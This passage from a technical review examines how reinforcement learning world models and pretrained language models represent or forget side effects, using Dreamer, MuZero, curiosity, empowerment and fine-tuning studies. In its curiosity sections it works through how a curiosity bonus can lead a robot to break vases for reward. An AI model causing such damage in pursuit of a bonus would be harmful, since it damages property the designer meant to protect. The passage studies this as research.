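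### Reconstruction in Dreamer

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a policy inside their own world model. The latent state $s_t$ has two parts. A memory $h_t$ carries forward the previous latent state and action, and a sample $z_t$ adds information from the current image. In the third version, DreamerV3, the world model's loss at each step is

$$L_t = -\log p(o_t \mid s_t) - \log p(r_t \mid s_t) - \log p(c_t \mid s_t) + 0.5\max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[\bar q_t \,\|\, p_t]\big) + 0.1\max\big(1, \mathrm{KL}[q_t \,\|\, \bar p_t]\big)$$

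The first three terms measure how well the latent state predicts the image $o_t$, the reward $r_t$, and whether the episode continues, $c_t$. In the other two, $q_t$ is the distribution of $z_t$ given the memory and the image, and $p_t$ is a guess at that distribution from the memory alone. KL measures the mismatch between them, and a bar marks the distribution that training holds fixed. The term weighted 0.5 improves the guess, and the term weighted 0.1 makes the latent state easier to guess.

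The policy learns to maximise predicted reward over sequences of latent states that the model generates, so representing the vase in those states would not by itself protect it.

Reconstruction favours features that cover many pixels and change often. Suppose the vase covers 16 pixels, each of which changes in brightness by 0.5 when the vase breaks, and the vase is intact in half of the training images. Without information about the vase, a decoder does best by drawing the average of the two cases, which adds an expected squared error of 1. For a screen of 1,000 pixels that switches at random between two pictures with the same contrast, the error is 62.5. If the robot breaks the vase so early that only 1% of the images show it intact, the error from the vase falls to 0.04. A model with limited capacity would then reduce its loss much more by recording the screen than by recording the vase.

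### Replacing reconstruction with values and actions

Burchi and Timofte (2024), in *MuDreamer*, removed the reconstruction term from DreamerV3 and added two others:

$$-\log p(R^{\lambda}_t \mid s_t) \;-\; \log p(a_{t-1} \mid x_t, s_{t-1})$$

The first trains the latent state to predict $R^{\lambda}_t$, an estimate of the return, much as MuZero does. The second trains the network to identify the last action from the previous latent state and the encoded new image $x_t$. The researchers also changed the weights on the KL terms and added batch normalisation, which rescales activations across a batch of examples. Without batch normalisation, the encoder's output became constant on some tasks.

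On 20 control tasks with plain backgrounds, MuDreamer averaged 785 points out of 1,000 and DreamerV3 averaged 740. With driving videos as backgrounds, MuDreamer averaged 517 and DreamerV3 averaged 84, barely above the 48 that random actions earned. In a task where the agent has to catch a small ball in a cup, the videos cut DreamerV3's score from 957 to 28 but MuDreamer's only from 931 to 905. Burchi and Timofte explain that a model using its capacity on the background can lose small but crucial objects. The ball mattered for reward and DreamerV3 still failed, so reconstruction gives little assurance that a model will represent a small vase in a busy scene.

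The latent state also kept visual detail without reconstruction. Burchi and Timofte trained a decoder that had no influence on the rest of MuDreamer, and with plain backgrounds it could redraw the scene. With video backgrounds, it drew the agent's body clearly against a blurred or single-coloured background. When they put more weight on making the latent state easier to predict, the drawings sometimes lost details of the floor and the agent's shadow. The agent controls its shadow, but the shadow doesn't affect the reward, so this is weak evidence that such pressure can remove features of that kind. The evidence is weak because the shadow follows from the position of the body, which the latent state still contained.

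Both added terms improved performance. With plain backgrounds, the average score fell to 648 without action prediction, to 629 without value prediction, and to 505 without either. Action prediction is more relevant to side effects because it can train a network to record a change that does not affect reward. However, these experiments measured its effect on scores, not on what the latent state contained.

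### Adding reconstruction to MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made the opposite change and added reconstruction to MuZero. A small network $\rho$ had to produce the real observation at each future step from the latent state that the model predicted for that step:

$$\ell_t^{\text{new}} = \ell_t + \sum_{k} \ell^{\rho}\big(\rho(z_t^k),\, o_{t+k}\big)$$

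This term applies to predicted states, so it trains the dynamics function as well as the encoder. In the delivery task, the latent state predicted after Short would have to contain enough information to draw shards. MuZero's usual loss does not require this.

Hamrick and colleagues compared training with and without reconstruction in two image-based games, Minipacman and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and in three tasks with simulated bodies. Final performance was about the same, but agents trained with reconstruction began to improve sooner in four of the five environments. The clearest difference was in a variant of MuZero that used search to compute its training targets but not to choose its actions. On Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a double pendulum, this variant earned no more than a random policy without reconstruction, but began to earn reward with it.

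Hamrick and colleagues conclude that reconstruction makes the model more faithful to the environment, and that the original model's errors compounded over successive steps. Their evidence is indirect because they report scores and learning curves, not a comparison of predicted and real states. The conclusion does fit the decoding experiments in Breakout, where the weight on the decoder's loss changed the decoded images but not the score.

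Another of their tests shows that MuZero's ordinary model can support good scores on familiar mazes without being accurate enough for extended planning in new ones. They trained agents on a limited number of Minipacman mazes, then gave them more search in new mazes. Scores tended to rise with the amount of search when it used the true simulator, but tended to fall when it used the learned model (rank correlation −0.54).

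### Curiosity as a reward for prediction error

A model can't learn about events that never appear in its data, even with an accurate loss function. Curiosity methods address this by rewarding the agent for finding such events. The agent computes this intrinsic reward, or bonus, itself and adds it to any reward from the designer.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, start from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what actually happened. Let $\phi(s)$ be the features that an encoder extracts from an observation, and let $f$ be a forward model that predicts the next features. If the model's prediction is a Gaussian distribution with mean $f(\phi(s_t), a_t)$ and a fixed variance $\sigma^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions, the surprisal is

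$$-\log p\big(\phi(s_{t+1}) \mid s_t, a_t\big) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big\|\phi(s_{t+1}) - f(\phi(s_t), a_t)\big\|^2 + \frac{d}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The last term is the same for every transition, so it doesn't help to rank them. Dropping it and writing $\eta$ for $1/\sigma^2$ leaves the bonus of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, introduced:

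$$r^{i}_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\big\|\phi(s_{t+1}) - f(\phi(s_t), a_t)\big\|^2$$

The agent receives a larger bonus where its forward model is wrong, and training the model reduces that bonus. Suppose $\eta = 2$ and one feature is 1 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one. If the model predicts 1 after Short and the vase breaks, the bonus is 1. Once training lowers the prediction to 0.1, the bonus falls to 0.01.

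The bonus depends on the features. If the encoder doesn't record the vase, breaking it causes no error and earns no bonus. If the features are the pixels themselves, the agent can earn a bonus for ever by watching leaves move in the wind. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the encoder by inverse dynamics, the task of inferring the action from two successive observations. The module minimises

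$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{inverse}} + \beta\,L_{\text{forward}}, \qquad \beta = 0.2$$

where $L_{\text{forward}}$ is half the squared prediction error. The inverse term also keeps the features from collapsing to a constant.

### What inverse dynamics keeps and drops

Inverse dynamics can train an encoder to record the vase because a breakage distinguishes Short from Wait. If a robot starts in the hall with an intact vase and chooses among its three actions with equal probability, recording the vase as well as the robot's place reduces the average inverse loss from $\tfrac{2}{3}\ln 2 \approx 0.46$ to 0. Once the vase is broken, recording it no longer helps, since Short and Wait both leave the robot in the hall with shards. A breakage that happens once therefore gives the encoder very few useful examples, or none if the robot's movements already reveal the action.

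Pathak and colleagues wanted the features to include whatever the agent controls and whatever affects the agent, such as a car driven by someone else, and to exclude everything else. The inverse task directly favours only what the agent controls. Burda and colleagues note that inverse-dynamics features may miss important things that the agent can't immediately affect. These can include delayed side effects. For example, when a vase dropped from a high-rise building breaks, the breakage gives no information about the action the agent has just taken.

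A multi-step version can capture delayed effects by inferring an action from the observation before it and another several steps later. Shards on the pavement would then help identify the earlier action of dropping the vase. However, the encoder may also record distractors if the agent's behaviour depends on them. Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026) tested this in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, using a two-dimensional maze with one added noise value. The encoder largely ignored the noise when the policy that collected the data did, and recorded more of the noise as that policy's actions depended more on it. Similarly, if a delivery robot took Short when the screen was red and Long when it was blue, its encoder would learn to record the screen's colour.

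In tests by Pathak and colleagues, inverse dynamics filtered out noise unrelated to the agent's actions. The agent had to find an object in a nine-room maze from the game Doom. Without noise, an agent with inverse-dynamics features and one that predicted pixels both solved the maze. When white noise covered 40% of the view, the agent with inverse-dynamics features still achieved a perfect score, while the one that predicted pixels struggled.

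### Pixel, random and inverse-dynamics features

Burda and colleagues compared feature types on a larger scale, in 54 environments that included 48 Atari games. The agents learned from the curiosity bonus alone, with no game score and no signal that a game had ended. The study compared pixels, inverse-dynamics features, the output of an untrained random network, and the features of a variational autoencoder, which learns by reconstructing images. They judged each type on whether its features are stable (fixed during training), compact (few enough to predict easily) and sufficient (containing all the important information).

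| Features | Stable | Compact | Sufficient | Results with curiosity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Yes | No | Yes | Poor in all nine games compared |
| Random network | Yes | Maybe | Maybe | Beat random actions in 70% of Atari games |
| Inverse dynamics | No | Yes | Maybe | Beat random actions in 75% of Atari games |
| Autoencoder | No | Yes | Yes | No better than random or inverse-dynamics features |

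Pixels contain the most information but gave the worst results, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the prediction error. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the Atari games. Their advantage was clearer in Super Mario Bros., where agents using them transferred what they had learned on one level to another with a night-time colour scheme, while agents using random features did not.

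Random features work well, so the scores are hard to interpret as evidence about side effects. A random network has learned nothing about what the agent controls, and it will pass on some information about both the vase and the screen. If an agent makes nearly as much progress with random features as with inverse dynamics features, progress in these games doesn't show that a model has separated the agent's effects from everything else.

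A curious agent's policy and forward model may also use separate representations. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, the policy has its own network, and the forward model only computes the curiosity bonus. The forward model could therefore predict a breakage accurately without the policy ever using that prediction to compare routes.

### The noisy-TV problem

Some outcomes remain unpredictable however much the agent learns. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model, the expected surprisal of a random transition equals its entropy, so the agent will seek out the most random transitions it can find. The standard example is a television that changes to a random channel whenever the agent presses a button. When Burda and colleagues put one in a maze with a reward at the far end, it drastically slowed learning with both random and inverse-dynamics features, although some agents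 eventually learned to reach the reward consistently.

Inverse dynamics filtered out the white noise in the Doom maze but doesn't solve this problem, because pressing the button really does change the picture. Accidental damage has the same structure. Take the clumsy robot again, with its 30% risk of breaking an intact vase on each short delivery and a caretaker who replaces broken vases. With $\eta = 2$, the best prediction for the vase feature is 0.7, and the expected bonus is

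$$0.7 \times 0.3^2 + 0.3 \times 0.7^2 = 0.21$$

The robot receives this amount on average each time it takes Short past an intact vase, even after it has nothing left to learn about the risk. The bonus is meant to encourage learning, but it permanently rewards the robot for putting vases at risk.

Disagreement methods replace the prediction error with the spread of predictions from several forward models, trained on the same data from different starting weights. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for the vase feature, the variance is 0.06. With enough data, all three should approach 0.7 and the variance should approach 0, although the outcome is as random as before. Plan2Explore combines this bonus with a Dreamer-style world model. It uses imagined sequences to train a policy to reach places where the models are likely to disagree, so the agent can seek out an uncertain outcome before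 experiencing it. The bonus only estimates how much the models have left to learn, and it disappears too early if models with the same architecture agree on a wrong answer.

Curiosity in Hindsight still uses prediction error as the bonus but gives the forward model extra information. After each transition, a separate network summarises the unpredictable part of the outcome, such as whether the clumsy robot happened to stumble. With this summary as an input, the forward model can predict the result and the bonus falls towards 0. The summary could copy the whole outcome, which would remove the bonus everywhere, so training penalises any dependence between the summary and the starting state or action. If Short always breaks an intact vase and Wait never does, the breakage depends on the action, so the summary can't reveal it. The bonus therefore lasts until the forward model learns the effect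 of Short.

### Learning from control instead of reward

Empowerment measures how many different outcomes an agent can reliably bring about. Let $Z$ be a skill, meaning a way of behaving that the agent can choose, and let $S_n$ be the state $n$ steps later. The empowerment of a starting state is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s_0) = \max_{p(z \mid s_0)} I(Z; S_n \mid s_0)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that the final state reveals about the skill.

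Suppose each skill in the delivery task is a sequence of two actions. Starting in the hall with an intact vase, the robot can end in any of the four states. For example, taking Short and then Long leads to the detour with a broken vase. Four reliable outcomes give an empowerment of $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. If the vase is already broken, only two outcomes remain, so empowerment falls to 1 bit regardless of the reward.

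Bastankhah and colleagues studied what an agent represents when it maximises empowerment. In practice, such agents train a network $q(z \mid \phi(s_0), \psi(s^+))$ to guess the skill $z$ from the starting state $s_0$ and a later state $s^+$, which are encoded separately by $\phi$ and $\psi$. The theory divides the state into a part the agent can control, an uncontrollable part that affects what it can control, and a part unrelated to control. Both encoders ignore the unrelated part if they keep only what helps to identify the skill and the policies don't depend on the state needlessly.

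Conversely, the outcome encoder is guaranteed to distinguish all configurations of the features related to control if those features change deterministically and, for any two configurations, some starting point can lead to either in $n$ steps. The original delivery task satisfies the reachability condition with two-step skills because all four states are reachable from the intact hall. The guarantee therefore covers permanent damage, which the theorems about general agents exclude by assuming that the agent can always return to any state.

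Both encoders can miss random effects, because an agent that maximises empowerment prefers actions with clearly distinct results. Suppose the clumsy robot has a fourth action, Smash, which always breaks the vase. Smash and Wait reliably produce different outcomes, while Short, which has a 30% chance of breaking the vase, produces a mixture of the two. Training can therefore drop Short, the ordinary delivery route, from the set of skills. The encoders then need not record how likely Short is to break the vase, even though the network would recognise deliberate breakage.

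Bastankhah and colleagues used METRA, an existing method for learning skills, in three environments. They added 5 noise dimensions to a maze described by 2 numbers, 10 to a four-legged robot described by 29, and a noisy 10-by-10 patch to 64-by-64 images of a kitchen. The learned representation varied at least 1,000 times as much with the real state as with the noise. In all three environments, agents trained for reward on the frozen representation did substantially better than agents given the raw noisy state. In the maze, linear probes recovered both coordinates of the agent's position almost perfectly.

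Bastankhah and colleagues also tested Deep Bisimulation for Control, which trains its encoder on rewards and predicted transitions, in a two-dimensional maze with five noise dimensions. One version rewarded the agent for approaching a fixed point, so both coordinates mattered. The other used the reward $-|x - x_{\text{target}}|$, which depends only on the horizontal coordinate. With this reward, the representation became much less sensitive to the vertical coordinate. They show this result only in graphs, without giving numbers.

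This is unusually direct evidence, because the agent controls its vertical position but the reward doesn't depend on it. The comparison also changes the reward while keeping the learning method the same. But the feature is the agent's own position, not a separate object, and walls in a maze could still make it relevant to the route. Lower sensitivity also doesn't prove that the information is gone, since a probe might still recover a feature that the encoder represents only weakly.

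In the same test, the bisimulation encoder recorded much more of the distractor noise when the noise changed gradually, so that its present value helped to predict the next. The exact bisimulation metric would ignore this noise, but the learned transition model had begun to predict it, so the encoder kept it. This fits the earlier finding that practical encoders tend to drop what they can't predict rather than everything irrelevant to reward.

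### Signals compared by feature

The table shows how each training signal pushes an encoder to handle three kinds of feature. A network may keep more than the signal requires.

| Training signal | Reward-relevant (the robot's place) | Controllable but unrewarded (the vase) | Uncontrollable and unrewarded (a video) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and value prediction, as in MuZero | Keeps | No pressure to keep | No pressure to keep |
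| Bisimulation metric | Keeps | Pressure to drop | Pressure to drop, though learned versions may keep predictable noise |
| Image reconstruction, as in Dreamer | Keeps, but may lose small objects | Keeps if it is large and changes often | Keeps, sometimes at the expense of small objects |
| Reward, value and action prediction, as in MuDreamer | Keeps | Keeps if it helps to identify the action | No pressure to keep |
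| Inverse dynamics alone | Keeps if it helps to identify the action | Keeps if it helps to identify the action | No pressure to keep, unless behaviour depends on it |
| Empowerment | Keeps if it is controllable or affects control | Keeps if the agent can change it reliably | No pressure to keep |

The table has no row for curiosity because the curiosity bonus is a reward for the policy, not a loss for the encoder. The bonus affects what the model learns by changing the data it trains on.

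### How curiosity adds side effects to the model and the world

A robot that has only ever taken Long has no data on what Short does to an intact vase. If the features record the vase, a curiosity bonus can lead the robot to collect this data by breaking vases, because the bonus is larger for outcomes the model predicts wrongly than for familiar ones.

The bonus can outweigh a reward that would otherwise protect the vase. Suppose Short always breaks an intact vase and deliveries begun among shards earn a reward of 0.3. Always taking Short is worth 3.7 and always taking Long is worth 4.74, so the robot does better under the designer's reward by sparing the vase. Suppose the robot also receives a bonus of $2(1-\hat p)^2$ for each breakage, where $\hat p$ is the probability of breakage that the forward model predicts. At first $\hat p$ is 0, so breaking the vase is worth $3.7 + 2 = 5.7$. If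 each training run starts with a new vase, the robot keeps breaking vases until $\hat p$ passes about 0.28. The bonus is then less than the 1.04 the robot loses by taking Short, so the robot returns to Long.

The bonus is worth pursuing only while it exceeds the reward lost, so the robot can stop producing data before its model is accurate. By then it has broken several vases, and its model may still put the risk at only 28% when the true figure is 100%. A larger bonus would make the model more accurate, but the robot would break more vases.

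Agents in games also cause changes that no designer rewarded. In Super Mario Bros., the agent trained by Pathak and colleagues learned to kill enemies without being rewarded for it. The researchers suggest that dying early confined the agent to familiar parts of the level, so killing enemies let it reach new areas. In Breakout, the agents trained by Burda and colleagues destroyed bricks without being rewarded for points, probably because a half-demolished wall is harder to predict than a complete one. These agents also learned to avoid dying, since a new game begins with a familiar wall. Curiosity can therefore discourage an event that leads back to something predictable, whether or not the event is harmful.

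Once the model predicts an outcome well, the bonus gives the agent no incentive to cause or avoid it. For example, Pathak and colleagues moved a curious agent from the first level of Super Mario Bros. to the third. It covered an average distance of 319 without further training, but only 98 after further training on curiosity alone. The agent couldn't get past a difficult point and had learned to predict the part of the level it could reach, so the bonus fell almost to 0 and the agent's policy deteriorated.

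The model may also lose what it learned about breakage. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module trains on data from the current policy, so once the robot goes back to taking Long, it supplies no more examples of breakage, and later updates can overwrite what the model learned. Dreamer trains on stored past experience, which keeps the breakages available for longer, but their share of the data shrinks as the robot adds ordinary deliveries.

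## Before-and-after studies: reinforcement learning on pretrained models

A robot that learns only from its own experience has to break a vase to find out that vases break, but one built on a pretrained language model may already know this. Such models first learn to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, some of which mentions glass falling and breaking. Vision-language models also learn from images paired with text. Developers then often train the model further with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding correct answers to maths problems. This raises the question of whether narrow reward training erodes what the model already knows.

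If a model's knowledge of vases doesn't affect its reward, reward training creates no pressure to keep or remove that knowledge. The knowledge could still disappear through catastrophic forgetting, which happens because the same weights serve many purposes and changing them for one task can disturb the others.

### Two ways to train a pretrained model

A typical forgetting study tests a model on a set of benchmarks, trains it on one new task and then repeats the benchmarks. Most studies compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce fixed example answers, usually written by people or another model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. Most of the studies below use GRPO, an algorithm that generates several answers to the same question, then makes those that score above the group's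 average more likely and the rest less likely. The policy here is the probability the model gives to each possible answer.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on maths, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter robot policy, to pick up a can in a simulator. They rewarded only success. They then tested the language model on six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming, and the robot policy on opening and closing drawers.

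Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best results at equal performance on the new task. Comparing one run of each method could mislead, because more training usually brings both more learning and more forgetting. Scores on earlier tasks barely changed as reinforcement learning improved the new skill, but they fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all in maths, where even small gains came with a sharp loss.

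### KL divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues explain this difference by how far training moves the policy. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it becomes large if $q$ gives very little probability to an outcome that is common under $p$. Swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes the result.

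Suppose a language model plans the delivery robot's route. Before training, it chooses Long 40% of the time and Short 10% of the time, and otherwise sends the robot to the wrong door. The reward is 1 for any plan that delivers the parcel, however long it takes. The table shows two trained policies that each succeed 99% of the time. One keeps the original four-to-one ratio of Long to Short, and the other was trained on demonstrations that always show Short.

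| | Before training, $\pi_0$ | Keeps the preference | Copies the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
| Short | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Wrong door | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ | 0 | 1.61 | 3.20 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ | 0 | 0.64 | 2.16 |

Both policies had to stop choosing the wrong door, which accounts for 1.96 of the first divergence in each case. The rest of the difference between them comes from choosing between two plans that earn the same reward.

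### The link between KL divergence and forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues report that $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$, measured on questions from the new task, predicts how much the model forgets on other tasks. They tested this most thoroughly with a small image classifier that first learned to label handwritten digits and items of clothing, then trained only on whether digits were odd or even. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies could score perfectly. Across about 500 runs per method, a quadratic fit on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting on clothing. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, explained 93%, while measures of how much the weights or activations had changed explained between 34% and 58%. In the language models, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

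Another test suggests that forgetting depends more on the learned policy than on the algorithm. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate labels closest to the image classifier's original policy, then used supervised learning to fine-tune the classifier on them. This model forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning.

Their theoretical argument explains why reinforcement learning tends to find a nearby policy. Let $S$ be the set of answers that earn the reward, and let $\pi_0(S)$ be the probability that the original policy gives one of them. For any policy $q$ that gives only correct answers,

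$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln \pi_0(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$, so the divergence is smallest when $q$ equals $\pi_0(\cdot \mid S)$, the original policy with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. In the delivery example, this policy chooses Long 80% of the time and Short 20%, and its divergence is 0.69. A policy that always chose Short would have a divergence of 2.30.

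Reinforcement learning samples answers from the current policy and reinforces the successful ones, so each update moves the policy towards a version of itself that produces only the successes. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the closest fully successful policy if each update fits its target almost exactly and the set of available policies has a suitable mathematical form. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the second condition. Ordinary small updates can also change the ratio between the probabilities of correct answers. For example, if the model stores one adjustable score for each plan, the first step raises the score for Long four times as much as the score for Short, because the model samples Long four times as often.

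The theorem therefore gives some reason to expect a pretrained habit of sparing vases to survive if the careful and careless plans earn the same reward. But neither the theorem nor the experiments explain why the distance between policies on the new task should predict forgetting on other tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues write that they still lack an explanation.

### Two explanations based on training data

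In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles, then tested it on the other tasks as well as harder maths problems and two safety datasets. When the largest Llama model trained on general knowledge, supervised fine-tuning raised its score on that task by 11.1 points and lowered its average on the others by 38.5. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 14.6 points with no loss on the others.

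Chen and colleagues then changed one part of the training at a time. Many developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward to keep the policy close to its starting point. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group learned less but forgot about as little. They conclude that the models forget little mainly because they train on on-policy data, meaning answers the model being trained has just produced. Models also forgot little under supervised fine-tuning when they generated a new set of answers at the start of each pass through the data.

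To explain this, they simulated a policy as a probability curve with two humps, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning moved probability from the old hump to cover the new target. Reinforcement learning moved the new hump towards the target and left the old one largely intact. But when the target was far from the new hump, reinforcement learning caused forgetting too. With only one hump, it caused slightly more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting thus depends on the model already having some behaviour close to what the task requires.

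Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, chose a task on which their vision-language models started with an accuracy of 0: putting nine shuffled pieces of a picture in order. The reinforcement learning run was long, at 27,360 steps, and included a KL penalty. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last three columns are benchmarks for finding described objects in images, reading documents and answering college-level questions.

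| Training | Steps | Puzzles | Objects | Documents | College |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 51.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 27,360 | 75 | 89.4 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Supervised, answers only | 400 | 80 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 22.4 |
| Supervised, reasoning written by GPT-4o | 4,100 | 78 | 52.5 | 92.1 | 46.1 |
| Supervised, reasoning from the model trained with reinforcement learning | 3,000 | 81 | 81.4 | 93.5 | 48.8 |

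The last row used ordinary supervised fine-tuning but lost far less than the two rows above it, so Zhang and colleagues credit the training data. Their explanation starts with a single small update. Raising the probability of a training example $u$ changes the log-probability of some older piece of knowledge $v$ by about

$$\eta\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(v) \cdot \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(u)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the update and each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which the weights $\theta$ would have to move to make that example more likely. The product doesn't change if $u$ and $v$ trade places. So if learning $v$ during pretraining made $u$ more likely, learning $u$ now should make $v$ more likely too. Answers that the original model already considers fairly likely are probably of this kind, and reinforcement learning trains on such answers because the model has to produce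 them first.

All three studies find that a model forgets less when it learns from answers like its own, but their explanations differ. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ and forgetting. When they trained their smallest Llama model on general knowledge, answers from a larger model produced more divergence than the model's own initial answers did (48.4 against 39.3) but less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). The correlation may understate the link, because it pools tasks on which the typical divergence differs by a factor of ten or more. The reversal within a single task is harder to reconcile with a general law linking divergence to forgetting.

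The data-based explanation by Zhang and colleagues also doesn't fit a result from Chen and colleagues, who trained models on correct answers sampled from the original model before training began and still saw severe forgetting. If it were enough for the original model to find the training answers likely, these answers should have caused the least forgetting. Generating new answers as the policy changes seems to matter too, but Zhang and colleagues got good results from a fixed set. The two studies used different tasks and settings, so the conflict is unresolved.

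### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Each of these studies trained a model on one new task, but in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence: medical questions, navigation, maths, visual puzzles and financial charts. They chose recent datasets that the models were unlikely to have seen during pretraining. The table gives average scores for a model with 4 billion parameters. GSPO is a variant of GRPO, and CPO is the method Luo and colleagues propose.

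| Training | Each task just after learning it | All five tasks at the end | 11 other benchmarks at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.5 |
| Supervised | 62.8 | 40.3 | 44.9 |
| GRPO | 59.3 | 48.5 | 53.1 |
| GSPO | 70.1 | 55.9 | 50.9 |
| CPO | 69.7 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

Reinforcement learning again caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but it still caused some. A KL penalty raised GRPO's final average on the five tasks from 48.5 to 52.2 for this model but gave no consistent gain across the three model sizes tested.

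Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty measures the divergence in the wrong place. It limits changes in the model's answers to the new task, while forgetting is a change in its answers to old ones. They prove that the loss on an old task is at most

$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens (words or parts of words), and $\bar D$ is the average divergence per token on the old task. For rewards between 0 and 1, answers of up to 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002, the loss can't exceed 0.1. With 1,000 tokens and a divergence of 0.002, the limit is 1, which rules nothing out. The proof applies to the old task whatever happens on the new one, so a small divergence on the new task offers no such guarantee.

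*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) supports the same distinction, finding that a KL penalty computed on old data preserves the model's old predictions as it learns. Replaying pretraining data also greatly reduced forgetting. Old data are often unavailable, so CPO discourages further changes to the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights brought almost no benefit.

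CPO's average on the 11 other benchmarks rose above the untrained model's, but its score on RealworldQA, which tests spatial understanding of everyday scenes, fell from 68.2 to 49.4. A developer who looked only at the average might miss this drop, even though spatial understanding would help a robot foresee what it might knock over.

Results for robot policies depend heavily on how training changes the weights. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, used GRPO to train a pretrained robot policy on a sequence of simulated tasks. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns only a correction:

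$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than $W_0$. On one set of tasks, average success rose by 24.3 percentage points to 81.2%, and the policy forgot almost nothing. Success on related tasks outside the training sequence rose from 51.5% to 57.1%. When Hu and colleagues instead trained all the weights with the same reward, success on the untrained tasks fell to 0.

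This loss shows that training on a model's own behaviour doesn't guarantee retention. However, average success on the trained tasks also fell, to 7.3%, well below its starting level, so the result looks more like a general breakdown in training than the gradual loss of whatever the reward ignored. A policy with only 12 million parameters broke down in the same way even though it trained with reinforcement learning.

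*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) trained language agents in two interactive environments, then tested them on general knowledge, maths and programming. It found that reinforcement learning methods often preserve earlier abilities better than supervised methods. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that reinforcement learning can degrade the original model's abilities, and that some developers remove the KL penalty entirely to encourage exploration.

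### What a lower benchmark score means

A model can score badly on a benchmark without having lost the knowledge being tested. Zhang and colleagues give an example from their supervised models. The object benchmark asks for a labelled box around an object, in a set format. After training only on puzzle answers, which are lists of numbers, the model often answered the object questions with lists of numbers too. Its score collapsed, but we can't tell from the score how much of its ability to find objects it had lost.

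Chen and colleagues cite studies in which a little retraining restored abilities that seemed lost, and one in which a carefully chosen prompt did the same. Luo and colleagues penalised answers shorter than 20 words during training, which might have lowered the model's scores on benchmarks that expect a word or two.

To get around this problem, Shenfeld and colleagues examined their networks' internal representations. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to each model before and after training and compared which paragraphs it represented as similar. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of similarities, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and a supervised model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved most of the original organisation. But the measure covers the whole representation, so a single feature, such as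 the fragility of glass, could disappear without changing the score much. Testing for one feature would require a probe, with the same controls as for any other network.

### Retained and consulted knowledge

A high benchmark score shows that a model has retained knowledge it can produce in response to a suitable question, but not that its actions during a task depend on that knowledge. A robot might correctly answer that a vase will break if someone walks into it, then walk into one because its instructions mentioned only delivering a parcel. Similarly, the general-agents theorem shows that a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it.

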